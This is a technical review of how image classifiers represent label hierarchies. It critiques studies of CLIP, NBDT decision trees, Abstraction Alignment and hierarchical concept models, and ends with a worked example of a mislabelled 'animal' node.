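A baseline that ignores the label hierarchy may still be trained on broader labels. Dhall, Makarova and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Image Classification using Entailment Cone Embeddings*, report that information about the hierarchy improves the classification of butterflies over a "hierarchy-agnostic" baseline. That baseline learns the family, sub-family, genus and species of every specimen, but isn't told how these labels are related. Comparing against it therefore can't show what the network would have learned from species labels alone.

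The small difference Ahn and colleagues found between superclass probes is the better evidence for Stevens's first conclusion. Their finding about shape and texture is a reason to doubt that broader labels add nothing.

### Captions that say "dog"

CLIP learns to make its internal activity for a photograph similar to that for the photograph's caption and different from that for other captions. Similar photographs may be captioned "beagle" or "dog", so the captions can supply the broader categories. A hierarchy in CLIP is therefore not evidence about what models learn from only the most specific labels.

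Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, measured how closely CLIP follows WordNet. In a perfect hierarchy, "dog" would be more similar to every breed than to any concept outside its branch. Their score takes the similarity between "dog" and its least similar breed, then counts the share of outside concepts that are at least as similar, leaving out ancestors such as "animal". They relaxed the cut-off slightly to limit the effect of outliers. For ImageNet photographs, the average violations were:

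| Representation of the photographs | Violations | With a shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained network | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The first two rows also provide a baseline for leaf-label classifiers, one that most studies of class distances lack. Related classes are already somewhat close in the pixels, and an untrained network preserves that closeness. Training then removes most of the remaining violations, but in CLIP's case both the photographs and the captions could have contributed. Repeating the measurement on a classifier trained only on leaf labels would help separate their effects.

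For text, the hierarchy appeared only after training. Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the photographs' representations are fixed and only those of the concept names can change. Leaving out noise, the best representation $a_k$ of a concept name is proportional to

$$\mu_k - \xi_k\, \mu_{\text{root}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average for photographs of concept $k$, $\mu_{\text{root}}$ is the average for all photographs, and $\xi_k$ is a number that depends on how often captions use the name. The word "dog" thus moves towards the average dog photograph, and the words take over whatever hierarchy the photographs have.

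The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that each caption names one concept on the path from the leaf class to the root, and that photographs captioned "dog" come equally from all breeds, although real captions surely favour some. It also assumes that the representation of "dog" is exactly the average of its breeds, and that the noise and the average of all photographs are small. Finally, it replaces CLIP's rule that every representation has length one with a penalty on large values, which must be strong for CLIP's own type of loss. In simulations, the hierarchy still transferred under a weaker penalty, and violations rose substantially when the researchers reassigned the broad captions to the wrong photographs.

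The model also gives the same representation to every concept that no caption names, except the root. If every caption named only a leaf class, "dog" and "vehicle" would therefore have identical text representations, even if the photographs clearly distinguished dogs from vehicles.

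## Using the structure to explain a decision

A readable hierarchy in a classifier could have three uses, each requiring different evidence. If the classifier labels a photograph "beagle" and someone wants to know why, the hierarchy could provide an explanation such as "animal, then dog, then beagle". It might also let the classifier answer "dog" when it can't determine the breed, and it might help developers find classes that the network groups badly.

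The step-by-step account makes the strongest assumption about the network. It explains the decision only if the network has features for "animal" and "dog" and uses them to reach "beagle". Otherwise it just restates the answer, because every beagle is a dog and an animal however the network reached its answer.

Suppose a classifier gives "beagle" 0.35, "basset" 0.30, "pug" 0.25 and "airliner" 0.10. The breeds add up to 0.90, so a rule that returns the most specific category above 0.80 would answer "dog". A researcher whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed proposed this rule for language models, so that a model unsure of someone's profession would answer "artist" instead of wrongly guessing "magician". The only structure the rule needs is a superclass that can be decoded, so it works even if all class means are equally far apart. It also needs accurate probabilities, so that answers with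 a probability of 0.90 are right about nine times in ten.

The search for badly grouped classes depends on how close classes are to each other, measured either by the distance between class means or by how the network spreads its probability across classes. If elephants are close to mushrooms, a developer can look for the reason without knowing whether the network has a feature for "animal".

### A decision tree built from the final weights

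*NBDT* turns a trained classifier into a sequence of decisions, such as animal or vehicle, then dog or cat. The method has five steps:

1. Take the final weights $w_i$ of each class and scale them to length one.
2. Run a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merges the closest classes or groups, until they form one tree.
3. Give each inner node the average of the final weights of the leaf classes below it.
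4. At each node, take the dot product of each child's weights with the penultimate activity $h(x)$, and apply softmax to get a probability for each child.
5. Multiply the probabilities along the path to each leaf, and answer with the leaf that has the largest product.

A node's score in the fourth step is the average of the class scores below it, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products. Once the tree exists, the method therefore needs only the network's class scores, and it would produce an "animal" decision whether or not the network had a feature for "animal".

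Averaging can also change the decision. If the scores are 9 for beagle, 0 for tabby, and 5 each for airliner and container ship, the ordinary classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 96%. In the tree, the animal node scores 4.5 and the vehicle node scores 5, so "animal" gets only 38%. Always following the more likely branch would therefore lead to a vehicle. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives "beagle" 0.38 and each vehicle 0.31, so "beagle" is still the top answer. But its path starts with "animal", which is less likely than "vehicle" in the tree, even though the ordinary classifier gives almost all its probability to the animals.

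Without further training, the tree was much less accurate than the network on collections with many classes. *NBDT* therefore adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = \beta_t\, L_{\text{leaf}} + \omega_t\, L_{\text{tree}}$$

Both terms are cross-entropies on the leaf label. $L_{\text{leaf}}$ uses the ordinary probabilities, and $L_{\text{tree}}$ uses the products along the paths. The weight $\omega_t$ grows from zero during training while $\beta_t$ shrinks, because the tree means little while the final weights are still close to random. Because the loss now contains a tree, this is no longer flat training, even though the labels are still leaf labels.

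These are the accuracies for ResNet-18:

| Images | Original network | Tree from the network's weights, with the extra loss | Tree from WordNet | Retrained network, used without its tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 94.8% | 94.4% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.9% | 77.1% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.6% |

On ImageNet, a tree built on the more accurate EfficientNet reached 76.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network. The extra loss thus removes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The tree built from the network's own weights also did better than WordNet's on all three datasets, as one would expect if a classifier groups classes by appearance.

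### The original network or a replacement

The tree shows which classes have similar final-layer weights in the original network, but not how that network reaches an answer, because the network computes all its class scores at once and picks the largest.

The gap in accuracy between the tree and the network sets a lower limit on how often they disagree. Before the extra training, the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14 points below the network's, so they must have given different answers on at least 14% of the photographs. On TinyImageNet the figure is at least 18%. For those photographs, the tree's path can't explain the network's answer, because it leads to a different one.

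The extra loss closes the gap in accuracy by changing the network, so an owner who wants to explain a classifier already in use would get an explanation of the changed network instead. If the owner deploys the tree itself, the path accurately describes the last step, because the tree computes those probabilities. But the path doesn't show how the network got from the photograph to $h(x)$, which is where anything like a concept of "animal" would have to form.

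### Names for the nodes

The clustering algorithm produces groups without names. *NBDT* names each group after its classes' lowest common ancestor in WordNet, so a node above "dog" and "cat" might be named "mammal". Every group gets a name this way, even one that formed by accident. WordNet also has no entries for many things a network can detect. Some nodes in the CIFAR-100 tree seemed to group classes by a cylindrical shape or a blue background, and the naming rule can't produce either description.

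The tree also depends on the network. A WideResNet with 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 put all the animals on one side and all the vehicles on the other. A smaller ResNet with 93.6% accuracy grouped frog, cat and airplane together. The paper's explanation is that more accurate networks have more sensible weights, but two networks are weak evidence for this.

To check a name, the researchers passed photographs of unfamiliar classes through the node and counted how many took the expected branch. The WideResNet's "animal or vehicle" node was right for roughly 80% to 95% of the photographs of new classes from CIFAR-100. In a comparison on TinyImageNet photographs, the retrained tree seemed to generalise better than the original ResNet-18:

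| Decision | Original network | Tree | Original, corrected for guessing | Tree, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnivore or hoofed animal | 51% | 68% | 39% | 36% |
| Motor vehicle, or ship or aircraft | 69% | 78% | 62% | 56% |

The last two columns are calculated for this reference. A node chooses between two branches, so a random choice is right half the time. The original network chooses among ten classes, and its chance level is 20%. The tree has no advantage when scores are measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. A fairer experiment would make the original network choose between the same two groups.

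Results for two other unfamiliar classes, seashores and teddy bears, suggest that the node names are only partly accurate. The tree sent 88% of seashore photographs, which contained no vehicles, to a branch of vehicles that usually appear against blue backgrounds. It also sent 90% of teddy bears to "animal", with more going to "dog" than to any other class. The "animal" node appears to respond to things that merely look furry as well as to unfamiliar animals, and part of the "vehicle" branch appears to respond to water.

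### People who read the trees

*NBDT* reports three surveys comparing the tree's paths with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classifier's answer. The surveys are about ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10.

In one survey, participants saw explanations for three photographs and had to pick the one the model had misclassified, without seeing its final answers. With the tree, they succeeded in 237 of 600 responses, which *NBDT* describes as nearly three times better than the 87 of 600 with saliency maps. Random guessing would succeed about 200 times in 600, so the tree helped a little and the saliency maps did much worse than guessing. The tree's errors were also hard to spot because about 37% of them happened at the last decision, which the researchers had hidden.

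Another survey used photographs so blurred that people without help named only 27% of them correctly. Participants then saw two conflicting answers, one from the original network with a saliency map and one from the tree with its path. Each model was right for 30% of the photographs, but participants agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the original network in 28%. The paper counts this as a gain in trust, but the tree's accuracy did not justify the extra trust.

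When asked directly which explanation they trusted, 66% of the participants who chose one preferred the tree. The share was 74% for photographs that both models had misclassified. A path of familiar words can evidently persuade people even when the answer is wrong, so it is more important that the names are accurate.

### Comparing a network's uncertainty with a human hierarchy

Boggust and colleagues leave the network as it is and compare its answers with a category graph that people have written. They call the average fall in entropy from one level of the graph to the next *abstraction match*. Their method, Abstraction Alignment, has two other measures:

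- *Concept co-confusion* measures how often the network divides its probability between two given categories.
- *Subgraph preference* is the share of cases in which the highest probability in one part of the graph exceeds the highest probability in another. The researchers used it to test whether language models prefer specific answers to general ones.

Abstraction match needs a baseline, because merging categories can never increase entropy. Suppose a network splits its probability equally between two classes. If we sort CIFAR-100's classes at random into 20 groups of five, there is about a 4% chance that the two classes land in the same group, which reduces the entropy to zero. With three random groups of the sizes of ImageNet's animals, artefacts and everything else, the chance is about 44%. A high match therefore means much more for narrow categories than for very broad ones.

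Co-confusion has a different weakness: as the formula stands, a class that often makes the network uncertain can score highly with classes it is never confused with. For two categories with total probabilities $v_k$ and $v_l$, the formula sums $-v_k \ln v_k - v_l \ln v_l$ over all photographs and divides by the value for an even split. A photograph with values of 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.47, while one with values of 0.37 and 0 contributes 0.53, even though the network gave the second category no probability. A developer should therefore look at the photographs behind each high score.

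The small ResNet that divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin had 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100. It split its probability in roughly the same proportions for two other photographs. In one case, all three classes were trees, so the entropy fell to zero at the level above. In the other, the classes belonged to unrelated categories, including "fruit and vegetables" and "large omnivores and herbivores", and the entropy didn't fall at all. Boggust and colleagues suggest that the network might have linked elephants and mushrooms because both are grey. The class probabilities alone look equally uncertain in both cases, but a broader answer would be safe only for the tree photograph.

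The network's answer was a single class or superclass for nearly half of the test photographs, which accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Its answer spanned at least four unrelated categories for almost a quarter of the photographs, which accounted for half of its mistakes. That works out to an error rate of about one in eight for the first group and two in three for the second. An owner could treat an answer that spans many unrelated categories as a warning sign, though a simple measure of how widely the probability is spread might work as well.

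The category "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty on photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, compared with 4% for random groups. "Vehicles 2" and "medium mammals" removed much less. So the method can find categories that the network groups differently than humans do. It can't show why, because it uses only the network's outputs, which Boggust and colleagues treat as a stand-in for its internal activity.

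### Models that receive the hierarchy

Two methods from 2026 build the explanation into the model. Both produce broader categories for ImageNet photographs, but their designers supplied those categories.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* starts from a frozen copy of CLIP, which learned from captions. It then trains on the leaf labels plus yes-or-no labels for 55 broad WordNet categories. For each category, the model computes one list of 16 numbers for "present" and another for "absent", and mixes them according to its estimate $p$ that the category is present:

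$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1-p)\,c^{-}$$

A single linear layer turns all the mixed lists into class scores. A sparse autoencoder then extracts finer concepts from the lists, which become additional labels for training the final model. This method starts with broad labels and finds narrower concepts. A classifier trained only on the most specific labels would have to do the reverse.

On ImageNet, the final model reached 78% accuracy, compared with 77% for a similar model without concept labels. For the 55 categories, it ranked photographs in a category above photographs outside it about 99% of the time. This is unsurprising for categories that served as labels.

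Twenty people judged the finer concepts, which CLIP had named. They accepted 68% of the names as examples of the broader category or as equivalent to it, compared with 4% of random words. They agreed that a photograph showed the named concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random photographs. These controls are lenient because a random ImageNet photograph will almost never show, for example, a ship. Photographs of other vehicles would have tested the name "ship" better.

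A person can also test the model's faithfulness directly by correcting a category, for example by replacing the mixed list for "animal" with its "present" list, and seeing whether the answer improves. On collections of birds and synthetic kitchens, correcting the finer concepts generally raised accuracy, although some corrections had no effect or slightly lowered it. The final model therefore uses these lists, as its design and training encourage.

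The visible categories may not explain the answer. WordNet places beagle and basset directly under "hound", so the two breeds have identical labels for all 55 categories. Whatever separates them must come from the finer concepts or from other information in the lists, which hold 880 numbers in total. A correction to "animal" inserts a list computed from the same photograph, so it can carry that information. Inserting the "animal" list from a photograph of another animal would test how much the answer depends on the category itself.

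Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, also begin with CLIP. They average its activity over the labelled photographs of each class, and then average the classes upward through a given tree. For ImageNet the tree is WordNet. For CIFAR-100, a language model generated it from the class names. Each step down the tree becomes the difference between a child and its parent, so the steps for a beagle add up:

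$$\text{animal} + (\text{dog} - \text{animal}) + (\text{beagle} - \text{dog}) = \text{beagle}$$

For a new photograph, the method searches from the root for the steps that best rebuild CLIP's activity. It considers only the children of the last node it chose, and keeps several partial paths so that it can recover from an early mistake. A linear classifier trained on leaf labels then uses only the weights of the chosen steps.

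Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy competitive with other methods, and higher than that of the other interpretable methods when each ImageNet class had only 25 training photographs. The recovered concepts also matched the supplied tree more closely. But the search can only return paths from that tree, so it could never combine "animal" with "vehicle". If it classifies a tabby as a beagle, it still gets credit for "animal". This measure therefore largely reflects whether the search chose the right leaf class, with partial credit for near misses. The paper does not test how changing a concept affects the answer.

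The paper also finds that the step from parent to child is nearly perpendicular to the parent in CLIP, but averages over a random tree could produce much the same angles. The descriptions of the steps also need caution. GPT-5 described the step from "bear" to "polar bear" as "thick matte white fur blending with snow", based on phrases that CLIP placed near that step. One of those phrases was "white cue ball", and the snow is part of the background rather than the bear.

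### An "animal" node that detects the outdoors

A background can give an entire node the wrong name. Imagine a classifier for animals and household objects, trained on photographs in which 95% of the animals are outdoors and 95% of the objects are indoors. Let $o$ be 1 for an outdoor background and $a$ be 1 if the photograph contains an animal, and suppose that the node turns this score into a probability of "animal":

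$$z = 4o + a - 2.5, \qquad p(\text{animal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

| Photograph | Probability of "animal" |
|---|---|
| Beagle on grass | 92% |
| Teapot in a kitchen | 8% |
| Beagle on a sofa | 18% |
| Teapot on a lawn | 82% |
| Empty lawn | 82% |

The node is right on 95% of ordinary test photographs, and all the classes below it are animals, so it gets the name "animal" from WordNet. The owner reads "animal, then dog, then beagle" and has no reason to doubt it.

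Several good tests would miss the problem. A test on held-out classes will still pass if the new animals also stand in fields. Removing the node's direction lowers the scores of the animal classes together, which shows that the network uses the direction but not what the direction detects.

A researcher has to vary the object and the background separately to expose the error. With equal numbers of animals outdoors, animals indoors, objects outdoors and objects indoors, the node's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Photographs of empty lawns provide a second check, much like the photographs of seashores used for the "vehicle" branch. Changing the background moves the score by 4, while changing the object moves it by only 1, which suggests that "outdoors" is a better name for the node.
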